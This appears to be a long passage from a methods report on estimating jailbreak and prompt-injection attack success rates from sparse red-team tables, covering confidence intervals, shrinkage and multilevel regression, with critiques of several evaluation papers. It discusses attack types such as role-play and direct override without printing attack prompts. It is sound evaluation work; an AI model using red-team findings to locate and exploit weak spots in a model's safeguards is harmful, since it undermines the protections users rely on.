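Arawjo found a median correlation of about 0.75 for individual items in a collection of ordinary benchmark results, so a correlation of 0.5 may not be high. Attack prompts may behave differently, but a team can estimate the correlation from its own repeated samples. Because this estimate is poor when there are few prompts, Anglin recommends a further correction, which multiplies the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are prompts. For ten prompts, this reduces 18 effective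 trials to about 14. Anglin's simulations involved several texts by each author, which has the same structure as several samples from each prompt. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval had 93.0% coverage with the design effect alone and 94.7% with both corrections.

Whether any of this is needed depends on the claim. If a team cares only about these ten prompts, perhaps because they are circulating online, then repeated samples are the right data and differences between prompts add no uncertainty. A team that wants to say something about fraud requests in general needs more prompts. (Multilevel models can handle the same problem by giving each prompt its own effect.)

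*The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of the chipmaker Qualcomm, shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of trial. The paper is about randomness in attack success rates, and its main proposal is to count a jailbreak as successful only if a judge returns a harmful verdict several times in a row. Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the measured ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. A stricter rule can't produce more successes, so only the size of the drop is informative. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed its randomness, and the drop disappeared. Repeated verdicts therefore measure the judge's consistency and give no information about how other prompts would fare.

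Monteuuis and colleagues calculate Wilson confidence intervals by counting 1,000 prompts, each run with five random seeds, as 5,000 trials. But the five runs of each prompt start from the same harmful request, so their results are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 5,000 runs give about as much information as 1,700 independent trials. At an ASR of 80%, the margin of error should then be about 1.9 points instead of 1.1. Treating the runs as independent is a mistake, but with so many prompts it would rarely change a conclusion.

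The number of prompts is a bigger worry. Elsewhere in the paper, they partly attribute a spread of up to 50 points between seeds to "the small 10-prompt evaluation set". Ten prompts and five seeds would make 50 runs, which is consistent with the success rates quoted in the text, such as 96%, 86%, 80% and 32%, all being multiples of 2%. If there were 50 runs, the interval around 80% should run from 67% to 89% even if all of them were independent, and from 56% to 93% with a correlation of 0.5. An interval calculated from 5,000 trials would run from 79% to 81%.

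### What authors do with tiny cells

Researchers have handled cells with only a few trials in different ways. *AMT-X* tests one harmful goal in each of seven categories on six models, so each category has six trials. The paper gives no intervals or p-values for individual categories, explaining that the counts are too small for asymptotic intervals, which become accurate only as the sample grows. It says the breakdown should be treated as "structured qualitative evidence" instead.

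The Clopper-Pearson interval is valid at any sample size, so a small sample isn't a good reason to omit it. For the weapons category, with five successes in six, the interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. For a category with six in six, it runs from 54% to 100%. Printing the two intervals side by side would have shown that the data can't distinguish the two success rates.

A better reason is that all six trials in a category use the same goal, so no formula can produce an interval for the whole category from them. The paper also biases its detailed breakdown upwards by taking it from the most successful of three identical runs. In that run, 79% of attacks met the stricter of the paper's two success criteria, compared with 67% and 69% in the other two.

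Xiong and colleagues report a rate for every category and warn about the smallest ones, but they give Wilson intervals only for totals over all 50 cases. Despite the warning, they name service disruption, which has four cases, as the category with the highest ASR. For the lowest, they consider only categories with at least ten cases and name data exfiltration. On Claude Opus 4.8, data exfiltration had a rate of 10%, while two smaller categories had no successes. Excluding those two was sensible, because no successes in two cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 78%, but the same rule would also have excluded service disruption.

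Small cells can still be informative. On Claude Opus 4.6, service disruption succeeded in four of four cases and data exfiltration in two of ten. The Wilson intervals, 51–100% and 6–51%, barely touch. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses the highest and lowest of seven categories and because the attack system learns from each failure, so the cases aren't fully independent. Still, without the separate result for service disruption, a reader would miss a plausible weak spot.

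*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests detectors meant to catch prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. It reports how often each detector misses an attack, along with a severity score, which is the average confidence with which the detector classed its missed attacks as harmless. If a detector missed fewer than ten attacks, the paper omits the severity score and its interval but still reports the miss rate.

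In one case, a detector missed four of 396 jailbreak prompts. The 1% miss rate is based on 396 trials, but the severity score would be an average of only four numbers, so it makes sense to report the miss rate and withhold the severity score. (The bootstrap interval for the miss rate is 0.3% to 2.0%. A Wilson interval would reach 2.6%.) A red team that averages a harm score over successful attacks could likewise withhold that average when there are too few successes. It shouldn't apply a minimum number of successes to the ASR itself, because that would hide cells with no successes in 300 trials, which are the best evidence of safety in the table.

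### Hiding and merging

A minimum number of trials is a more natural rule for the ASR. The evalstats toolkit reports no statistics below 15 trials, a cut-off that Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by the simulations. Such a rule stops people from reading too much into noise, but with 576 cells and five trials in each, it would leave the whole table blank. It would also hide a cell with four successes in five, for which even the cautious Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 28%. Readers may also take a blank to mean that the team tested the cell and found nothing.

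When a cell has fewer trials than the minimum, it seems better to leave out only the percentage and the heatmap colour, which mislead people, and still print the count, such as "4 of 5", with its interval. This takes almost no effort and lets readers see which cells need more trials.

Merging cells gives tighter intervals, but for an average across the cells rather than the rate in each one. Suppose a team combines the six transformations for one harm category and attack type. If five have a true success rate of 15%, the sixth has a rate of 50%, and all six get the same number of trials, the merged rate is about 21%. The merged interval can be valid for that average, but the report no longer shows that one transformation succeeds half the time.

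Merged rates also depend on how many trials come from each cell. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10% in one cell and 50% in another. If the team runs 25 trials in the first cell and 5 in the second on one model, and 5 in the first and 25 in the second on the other, the expected merged rates are 17% and 43%, although the models are equally safe. Using the same fixed cell weights for both models would prevent this.

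Merging cells is most defensible when the team decides on it before seeing any results and has a reason to treat the cells as one, for example that the model's filter decodes two encodings in the same way. A team that merges afterwards can make almost any cell look better by choosing which cells to combine it with. Merging also borrows heavily across cells, which separate reporting was supposed to avoid, because it gives every trial in the group the same weight, however different the cells are.

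### The interval for the worst cell

A 95% interval contains the true attack success rate about 95% of the time when the team chose the cell in advance. That coverage doesn't hold if the team picked the cell because it had the highest observed rate, since the winner's curse biases the interval upward along with the estimate.

In the 60-cell example, the Wilson interval for the top-ranked cell usually misses the true rate. With ten trials per cell and a true rate of 15%, an interval misses only when its cell has four or more successes. This happens in three of the 60 cells on average, which matches the method's nominal 5% error rate, but those cells are the ones at the top of the ranking. The top cell's interval therefore contains the true rate only if no cell has more than three successes, which has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval raises coverage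 for the top cell to only about 55%.

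## The case for partial pooling: estimating a cell with help from the others

The interval for the top-ranked cell misses the true rate so often because it is calculated without the other 59 cells. Results from those cells suggest that a true rate of 45% would be very unusual, and partial pooling uses that information.

There are three basic ways to estimate a table of rates. With no pooling, each cell's estimate is its own observed rate, as in the previous section. With complete pooling, every cell's estimate is the overall rate. Partial pooling puts each estimate somewhere between the two. A case study from Stan, a software package for Bayesian statistics, treats these as points on one scale. No pooling corresponds to assuming that the true rates vary without limit, and complete pooling to assuming that they don't vary at all, but few red teams would believe either assumption.

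Supporters of partial pooling argue that the table provides evidence of how similar the cells are, so analysts don't have to make the assumption of similarity that supporters of separate reporting object to. If the observed rates vary little more than they would by chance, the cells are probably similar, and each cell's estimate can rely heavily on data from the others.

### Stein's result and 18 baseball players

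The best-known argument for shrinkage comes from a theorem in Stein (1956), *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. Stein considered several unknown quantities, each measured once with normally distributed error of the same known size. He proved that with three or more quantities, another method has a lower expected total squared error than the usual one of estimating each quantity by its own measurement, whatever the true values are. In 1961, James and Stein gave a simple formula for such a method.

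Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried a version of it on baseball. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and used the share of hits in those 45 attempts to predict each player's share for the rest of the season. They first transformed the shares so that chance error had a variance of about 1 for every player. If $X_i$ is a player's transformed result, $\bar X$ the average and $k$ the number of players, the estimate is

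$$\bar X + \left(1-\frac{k-3}{V}\right)(X_i-\bar X), \qquad V=\sum_j (X_j-\bar X)^2$$

$V$ measures how spread out the results are. If all 18 players had been equally good, $V$ would have averaged 17. It was about 19, so nearly all the spread could have been luck, and the formula moved every player's estimate 79% of the way to the average.

The total squared error fell by a factor of 3.5, from 17.56 to 5.01. On the ordinary scale, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 6.5 percentage points to 3.5. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

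Efron and Morris say that they chose examples where they expected partial pooling to do well, though they also included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, to make the test harder. Complete pooling, which predicts the overall average of 26.5% for every player, would have done almost as well, with a typical error of 3.7 points. The study is therefore good evidence against taking 18 noisy rates at face value, but weak evidence that partial pooling beats complete pooling.

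The strict form of the theorem doesn't hold for attack counts either. If half the cells have a true rate of 0% and the other half 100%, every raw rate is exactly right and shrinkage can only add error. For red-team cells, the argument for shrinkage therefore depends on an assumption about which true rates are plausible, which the beta-binomial model includes explicitly.

### A prior worth ten trials

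The model assumes that the cells' true rates come from a beta distribution, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ for a rate $p$. This distribution is the prior, which describes what the team believes about a cell before looking at its trials, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Using one prior for all cells assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing results, the team has no reason to expect any particular cell's rate to be higher or lower than the others. If the team already knows that encoding attacks rarely work on the model being tested, this assumption is wrong, and a multilevel model with separate effects for each attack type is more suitable.

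If a cell has true rate $p$, the chance of $s$ successes in $n$ trials is proportional to $p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$. By Bayes' rule, the team multiplies this by the prior, which gives

$$p^{a+s-1}(1-p)^{b+n-s-1}$$

This is another beta distribution, with $a+s$ in place of $a$ and $b+n-s$ in place of $b$. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

$$\hat p = \frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

In words, the team starts each cell's tally with $a$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures, adds the real ones, and takes the share of successes. Writing $m$ for the prior mean and $\kappa = a+b$ for the number of imaginary trials, the same estimate is

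$$\hat p = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{s}{n} + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\cdot m$$

*DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing mathematics training data, uses this estimate to score topics with few sampled questions. It sets $m$ to the overall rate and treats $\kappa$ as a smoothing strength.

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 8.5$, the prior has a mean of 15% and is worth ten trials.

| Result | Raw rate | Weight on the cell's own rate | Pooled estimate |
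|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 33% | 23% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 50% | 28% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 91% | 38% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 50% | 7.5% |

The same raw rate of 40% leads to three different estimates because it is much stronger evidence after 100 trials than after five. Pooling can therefore change how cells rank. A cell with 30 successes in 100 has a lower raw rate than one with 2 in 5, but a higher pooled estimate, 29% against 23%. Efron and Morris found a similar case in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed prevalence was 29% above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 points. The next was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, the estimates were 3.5% above for the first city and 19% above for the second.

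The model also gives narrower intervals. For three successes in ten, the middle 95% of the updated distribution runs from 8% to 43%, while the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%.

If the prior is right, these estimates have no winner's curse. Among all the cells that show four successes in ten, the true rates average 28%, and the average is the same among those that have the highest estimate in the table. If the prior is wrong, pooling only partly protects against the winner's curse.

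The gain in accuracy depends on the number of trials. The next table gives the typical error when the true rates follow this prior and the team knows $a$ and $b$.

| Trials per cell | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.2 points | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 10.8 points | 10.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 10.8 points | 3.2 points |

Partial pooling adds too little accuracy to justify the extra work when each cell has 100 trials, but when each cell has only five, raw rates are less accurate than using the same estimate for every cell.

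### Measuring how alike the cells are

In practice nobody knows $a$ and $b$, so the team has to estimate them from the table. The method rests on a distinction that Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, draw for AI agents: the spread in the observed rates is a sum of real differences and chance. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates and every cell has $n$ trials,

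$$\text{observed variance} = \tau^2 + \frac{m(1-m)-\tau^2}{n}$$

Take 60 cells with ten trials each and an overall rate of 15%. If the true rates were all equal, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 11.3 points. Suppose the team finds 15.2 points instead. Solving for $\tau$ gives a standard deviation of 10.7 points for the true rates, and the number of imaginary trials is

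$$\kappa = \frac{m(1-m)}{\tau^2}-1 \approx 10$$

which is the prior used above. A team that forgot to subtract the chance part would get $\kappa \approx 4.5$ and shrink too little, leaving a cell with four successes in ten at 32% instead of 28%.

If there is no excess spread, $\tau^2$ is zero, $\kappa$ is infinite, and every cell gets the overall rate. This complete pooling is right for the earlier example, in which all 60 cells had a true rate of 15%. But the excess there is zero only on average, and in any one set of results the observed variance might easily be a fifth larger than expected. The team would then estimate $\kappa$ at about 44 and give the top cell, with an observed rate of 45%, an estimate of about 21%, which is still too high but much closer to 15%. When the observed variance is smaller than expected from chance, the usual rule is to set $\tau^2$ to zero.

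With unequal cell sizes, it is easier to choose the $a$ and $b$ that make the whole table of counts most likely. The probability of a cell's result, averaged over all the rates it might have, is

$$P(s \mid n) = \binom{n}{s}\frac{B(a+s,\; b+n-s)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, and the team maximizes the product of these probabilities over all cells. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the model this way to data that include AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They wanted to predict how often at least one of many attempts would succeed from far fewer attempts, and their predictions were better than those from earlier methods. Because the formula allows a different $n$ for each prompt, they could also spend more trials on the prompts that rarely succeeded. They do assume that every attempt at a prompt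 has the same chance of success, which rules out attackers who learn from their failures.

### When the prior is itself uncertain

Empirical Bayes estimates $a$ and $b$ from the data and then treats them as known. It is quick and usually works well with hundreds of cells, but its intervals are too narrow when there are only a few.

A cell's true rate is uncertain for two reasons. Even if the team knew the prior exactly, the cell's few trials would leave a range of plausible rates. The team also doesn't know the prior exactly, and a different $a$ and $b$ would move the estimate. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

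$$\operatorname{Var}(p\mid \text{data}) = \mathrm{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p\mid a,b,\text{data})\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[p\mid a,b,\text{data}]\big)$$

Simple plug-in empirical Bayes leaves out the second part. In a full Bayesian analysis, the team also puts a prior on $a$ and $b$ and averages over all the values that fit the data, so the interval includes both parts.

The omission is most obvious when the estimated excess spread is zero. If a table has six cells with ten trials each, and their true rates follow the prior above, a rough normal approximation suggests that the observed rates will show no excess spread about a quarter of the time. The plug-in method then gives every cell the overall rate with an interval of zero width, even though 60 trials can't establish that the cells' true rates are identical.

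Stan's case study gives a full Bayesian analysis of the same 18 baseball players. The 80% interval for $\kappa$ runs from about 25 to more than 200. At the low end, a player's own 45 attempts count for nearly twice as much as the prior, and at the high end for about a fifth as much. Clemente hit 40% in his first 45 attempts, and his estimate would be 35% at the low end and 29% at the high end. Averaging over the possible values of $\kappa$ gives 32%, with an 80% interval of 26% to 39%. Efron and Morris's single shrinkage factor gave 29%, and Clemente's rate for the rest of the season was 34.6%.

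A full analysis still depends on the shape of the prior. When the case study replaces the beta distribution with a normal distribution on the log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), Clemente's estimate drops back to 29% and its interval narrows to 25% to 35%. Eighteen players are too few to choose between the two shapes, and many red-team tables have even fewer rows.

A team can check whether partial pooling predicts its own data better than estimating each cell separately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had help from a language model with people who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted models that treated the tasks as unrelated and models that partially pooled them. They chose the partially pooled version for their participant-level results using leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores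 a model on how well it predicts each observation from the rest.

### Tests on AI systems

The most direct evidence about small groups comes from ordinary benchmarks. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated how accurately four language models answered questions on particular topics. They drew small samples from large datasets 1,000 times and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full dataset. Their version of empirical Bayes shrinks each topic's estimate towards a regression model's prediction rather than a single overall average.

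On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the pooled estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the raw rates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The gains came mainly from topics with 15 or fewer questions. On larger topics, the pooled estimates stayed close to the raw rates. But on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most topics have plenty of data, their error was 60% higher than that of the raw rates, although both errors were tiny.

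The 95% intervals were on average 20% narrower than those for the raw rates. Their coverage was above 90% in most cases, so some of the narrowing made them miss the true value a little too often. The 30% drop in squared error is much smaller than the baseball study's 71%, but it is probably a better guide to what a red team could expect, because Fogliato and colleagues tested many datasets with real differences between topics. However, a model's accuracy on history questions may vary in a more regular way than its response to attacks.

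*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) applies the idea to repeated trials of a fixed AI system. It replaces the single beta distribution with a mixture of up to four. A mixture can describe, for example, a large group of tasks with success rates near 5% and a small group near 60%, which a single beta distribution fits badly. For $k$ attempts at each task, the paper estimates the chance that all of them succeed, the chance that at least one does, and the average of this second chance over every number of attempts up to $k$.

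A red team would care most about the chance of at least one success, since attackers can retry. Raw rates estimate this chance poorly. If a task shows no successes in five trials, its raw rate is zero, which implies that 60 attempts would also fail. But a task with a true success rate of 3% would usually show no successes in five trials, and it would have an 84% chance of at least one in 60. A distribution of success rates fitted across tasks allows for this possibility.

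The test used 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded trials per task. Tironi and colleagues estimated results for 60 attempts from five of those trials and used all 80 as the reference. The table shows the error averaged over two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60.

| Data | Tasks per benchmark | Error from raw rates | Error from beta mixture |
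|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30–53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

Pooling has an advantage when extrapolating from fewer than $k$ trials per task. With $k$ or more, a direct count is more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it. Pooling also can't make up for having few tasks. On one 30-task benchmark, the 95% intervals from five trials per task contained the reference value in all 60 cases, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average.

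These errors are for whole-benchmark totals, and the data come from reasoning questions, not attacks. The study shows that five trials per task can reveal a lot about the distribution of success rates, but it doesn't test whether pooling gives a good estimate for any one task.

One of its results should worry a team looking for a small group of weak cells. With five trials per task, the selection rule chose a single beta distribution in every fit to the science data, even with 3,600 questions. With 35 or more trials, it chose two or more components in 75% of the fits. Five trials per task were too few to justify the extra components, so a sparse red-team table could contain a cluster of weak cells and still seem to follow one smooth distribution.

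### Which cells lose accuracy

Shrinkage can lower the total error while raising the error in some cells. It worsened the predictions for three of the 18 baseball players, including Clemente. Efron and Morris calculate that in the worst case, the expected squared error for a single player could be 4.6 times that of the raw estimate, even though the expected total is always lower.

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the condition for a single unit. Moving an estimate all the way to the centre helps only if the squared distance between the true value and the centre is smaller than the sampling variance of the raw estimate. When the estimate moves only part of the way, the true value can be further out before shrinkage does harm. If $w$ is the weight on the cell's own rate, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error when

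$$(p-m)^2 < \frac{1+w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With ten trials and a prior worth ten more, $w$ is one half, and the condition holds for true rates between about 4% and 42%. If the true rates follow the prior, about 84% of cells fall in that range and gain from pooling. Another 14% have lower rates, and pooling makes them look less safe than they are. For a cell with a true rate of 1%, the typical error rises from 3 percentage points to 7.

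The remaining 2% of cells have true rates above 42%. At a true rate of 50%, the pooled estimate averages only 32.5%, and its typical error is 19 points, compared with 16 for the raw rate. Total squared error weights all cells equally, but the red team most needs to find these high-rate cells.

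## Multilevel models for harm category, attack type and transformation together

The beta-binomial prior pulls every cell's estimate towards the same average, ignoring the cell's harm category, attack type and transformation. But a red team has far more trials for each of these labels than for each cell. In the 576-cell design, a cell has about five trials, while each harm category has 250, each attack type 375 and each transformation 500. If role-play works well across almost all harm categories and transformations, its 375 trials will show that, and the estimate for a role-play cell should start above the overall average.

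A multilevel model does this for all the labels at once. It is a regression in which the effects of the harm categories come from a distribution that the analyst estimates from the data, and the same goes for attack types and transformations. (To avoid confusion with the AI model under test, this section mostly calls it "the regression".)

### Building the regression

The regression works with log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because effects can then add up without pushing a rate below 0% or above 100%. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 15% has log-odds of about −1.73. The simplest version, for harm category $h$, attack type $a$ and transformation $t$, is

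$$\text{logit}(p_{hat}) = \mu + \alpha_h + \beta_a + \gamma_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and each other term raises or lowers the log-odds for one label. This version assumes that role-play multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in every cell. If role-play doubles the odds, a 15% success rate rises to 26% and a 50% rate rises to 67%.

Real results are rarely that regular. Role-play may work well for misinformation and badly for weapons, or work only after translation. Interactions allow for this, and the full regression has three pairwise interactions, one three-way interaction and an effect for each base prompt $b$:

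$$\text{logit}(p_{hatb}) = \mu + \alpha_h + \beta_a + \gamma_t + (\alpha\beta)_{ha} + (\alpha\gamma)_{ht} + (\beta\gamma)_{at} + (\alpha\beta\gamma)_{hat} + \delta_b$$

With 576 cells, this gives 26 main effects, 216 pairwise interactions and 576 three-way interactions, before counting the prompts. 3,000 trials are too few to estimate 818 free coefficients well. The multilevel version therefore assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, such as $\alpha_h \sim N(0, \sigma_\alpha^2)$. It estimates these eight standard deviations along with the effects, and they determine how far each effect shrinks towards zero.

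The table shows what a standard deviation in log-odds means for rates when the average cell is at 15%.

| Standard deviation | Where about 95% of the rates fall |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.6% to 17.7% |
| 0.5 | 6% to 32% |
| 1 | 2% to 57% |

A large $\sigma_\beta$ means that some attack types are much stronger than others across harm categories and transformations. A large $\sigma_{\alpha\beta}$ means that the best attack depends on the harm category. The three-way term, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\alpha\beta\gamma}$, captures effects specific to one combination of harm category, attack type and transformation. If the estimate of $\sigma_{\alpha\beta\gamma}$ is close to zero, the regression treats a surprising result in one cell as chance.

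This is also the hardest of the seven label spreads to estimate. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how language models rate classroom transcripts, fits a crossed model with every interaction among four factors, giving 15 variance components. It has to merge the highest-order interaction with the residual error, as would a model of a red-team table with one trial per cell. Five trials per cell separate a real peculiarity from chance, but only weakly.

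Dropping the interactions doesn't solve this. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a regression with main effects only, and warns that its residual includes interactions and should not be treated as pure repeat noise. In a red-team table, leaving out the interactions makes the estimates for unusual cells wrong and their intervals too narrow.

An analyst also has to decide which effects to treat as random and which as fixed. Random effects share an estimated distribution, while fixed effects each get a separate coefficient. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because evaluators want their conclusions to extend to items and wordings they could have sampled but didn't. It treats AI models as fixed, because evaluators choose those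 deliberately. Attack types are a borderline case, because teams choose them deliberately too, but treating them as random lets the estimates for types with little data draw on data from the others.

The prompt effects $\delta_b$ replace the design effect from the section on separate reporting, since trials that share a prompt now share a term. The model still assumes that different prompts are unrelated. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) relaxes this assumption by clustering prompts with similar meanings, and tests the method on four attacks from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. All four had success rates above zero, so the test doesn't cover cells with no successes, which are the hardest to estimate.

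### A table with an empty cell

Suppose a team runs 40 trials in each of eight cells and never gets round to the ninth.

| | Direct override | Persuasion | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| Fraud | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) | 14 (35%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (20%) | 12 (30%) | no trials |

Most people would guess that the empty cell's rate is above the overall 19%, because misinformation has the highest rate in both columns where the team tested it, and role-play has the highest rate in both rows where it has results.

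A rough calculation shows how the regression combines these two facts. Treat each observed log-odds as a measurement with error variance $v = 0.2$, about right for 40 trials at 15%. Let the row and column effects both have variance $\sigma^2$ and the interactions variance $\tau^2$, and write $s^2 = \tau^2 + v$. The best estimate for the empty cell is then a weighted sum of the other eight. The four cells that share its row or column each get the weight

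$$w = \frac{6\sigma^2 + s^2}{12\sigma^2 + 8s^2}$$

and the other four each get $\tfrac14 - w$. If labels made no difference ($\sigma = 0$), every cell would have a weight of 1/8, which is complete pooling. If noise and interactions were negligible, $w$ would be 1/2 and the other cells would have weights of −1/4. The negative weights make sense because those four cells show how high the rate is without role-play or misinformation, and the calculation has to subtract that baseline.

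The rows and columns in this table suggest a $\sigma$ of about 0.7. The result then depends on $\tau$, the spread of the interactions.

| Assumed $\tau$ | Estimate for the empty cell | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 24% to 64% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 17% to 68% |
| 1 | 27% | 3% to 82% |

The eight observed cells provide little evidence about which line is right. Fitting a mean, two row differences and two column differences leaves three independent comparisons for estimating $\tau$, and each is noisy.

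Even a perfect estimate of $\tau$ would give only the typical size of an interaction, not the interaction in the empty cell, which the regression sets to zero for lack of data. If role-play succeeded on 90% of misinformation requests, perhaps because the model complies when asked to play a tabloid editor, the eight observed cells would look the same. The estimate of 40% is a good reason to test that cell next, but it isn't reliable enough to use in place of a test.

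A cell may also be empty because testers thought the combination was pointless or because their first attempts returned errors. The regression assumes that the empty cell is like the others apart from its labels, and nothing in the table can confirm that.

A few trials help a lot. If the team runs five in the empty cell and four succeed, the estimate with $\tau = 0.3$ rises from 40% to about 52%. The beta prior from the last section would put the same cell at 37%. So in this case, using the labels makes the regression quicker to recognise a weak spot. The labels work the other way for a weak spot in a row and column that otherwise look safe. (The section on when pooling hides a weak spot looks at structured regressions for small subgroups in more detail.)

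### Why the prior on the spread matters

An ordinary logistic regression with a separate fixed coefficient for every cell fails when a cell has no successes. A run of failures becomes more likely as the cell's success rate falls toward zero, so the best-fitting log-odds is minus infinity. Statisticians call this problem separation. Software usually stops at a large negative number and reports a very large standard error. A regression with only main effects has the same problem when an attack type never succeeds in any cell.

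A multilevel model avoids the problem because the shared distribution makes extreme log-odds implausible. With a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, a cell with no successes in ten trials gets an estimate of about 7.6%, close to the estimate from the beta prior.

The analyst still needs a prior on each standard deviation, and with six transformations or three harm categories the data can't do much to correct a bad one. The estimates stay noisy if the prior is too wide, and if it is too narrow the model pulls all the cells together, however much they differ.

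Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide an example. HiBayES is a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with multilevel Bayesian regressions. In one of their examples, two language models each take two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. The regression is nested, so each benchmark's effect varies around its domain's effect, which varies around the language model's:

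$$\text{domain} = \text{model} + \sigma_{\text{domain}}\,z, \qquad \text{benchmark} = \text{domain} + \sigma_{\text{benchmark}}\,z'$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are standard normal variables. Every one of these spreads has a HalfNormal(0.1) prior, which is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. It puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2, and at an average rate of 15%, even a spread of 0.2 keeps most cells between 11% and 21%.

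This did little harm in their data, where each benchmark had 257 to 3,498 items. In another example with the same prior on the spread between domains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Those rates differ by 1.8 in log-odds, far more than expected under the prior, but the estimates stayed close to the observed rates because each domain had over a thousand items.

When cells are sparse, a HalfNormal(0.1) prior on the spread between cells can outweigh the data. Suppose 60 cells have ten trials each, and their true rates have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a spread of about 1 in log-odds. On average, the 600 trials would favour the right spread over no spread by a factor of about 1,000. But the prior favours a spread near zero over a spread of 1 by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. At a spread of 0.1, a cell with four successes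 in ten gets an estimate of 15.3%, compared with 28% under the earlier beta prior. The heatmap would be almost one colour, and the intervals would be misleadingly narrow.

Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative and recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors alone and judges whether the results look plausible. Such a check would reveal this problem, because the cells in nearly every simulated table would be within a few points of each other. A red team that borrows the published example should widen these priors first. HalfNormal(1) or an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 would allow for the differences that red teams commonly find.

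The paper presents the framework as robust with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It bases that claim mostly on the general theory of multilevel models, citing textbooks. Its nearest example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task for each language model. But that dataset has 11,650 observations in total, and the analysis was meant to estimate the effect of reasoning effort across tasks. It didn't test whether estimates from a handful of trials match the rates from many more trials.

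One of the paper's decision rules is unsafe for sparse cells. Under this rule, two performances count as equivalent if one estimate's 95% interval lies inside the other's. Consider one cell with 15 successes in 100 trials and another with 1 in 5. Their Wilson intervals are 9% to 23% and 4% to 62%, so the cells would count as equivalent, although the second could easily have a true rate of 50%. The less data a cell has, the more often it would be judged equivalent to others. A better rule would set a margin in advance, say five percentage points, and require a high probability that the difference is smaller than that.

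Nesting is also the wrong structure for most red-team tables. A nested regression would treat role-play for fraud and role-play for misinformation as unrelated effects, each varying around its own harm category's average. For the empty cell in the example, the estimate would start from the misinformation average of about 25% and take no account of how well role-play works in other harm categories. The HiBayES software supports a better structure than the one in the paper's example. According to its *Getting Started* guide, users can specify main effects for several factors and then add their interactions, though the guide warns that the package is still in development.

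### Checking the fit

Software usually fits these regressions by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its probability. The first check is whether several chains with different starting points agree. The usual measure, $\hat R$, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. The software also counts divergences, which are points where the simulation went numerically wrong.

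Sparse tables tend to cause divergences. When a spread $\sigma$ is close to zero, all its effects must be close to zero too, and the sampler gets stuck in that narrow region. The usual fix is to write each effect as $\sigma z$, with $z$ standard normal, and sample $z$ instead. Luettgau and colleagues do this in their examples. However, a badly chosen regression can still converge, because convergence only means that the computer has found that regression's answer.

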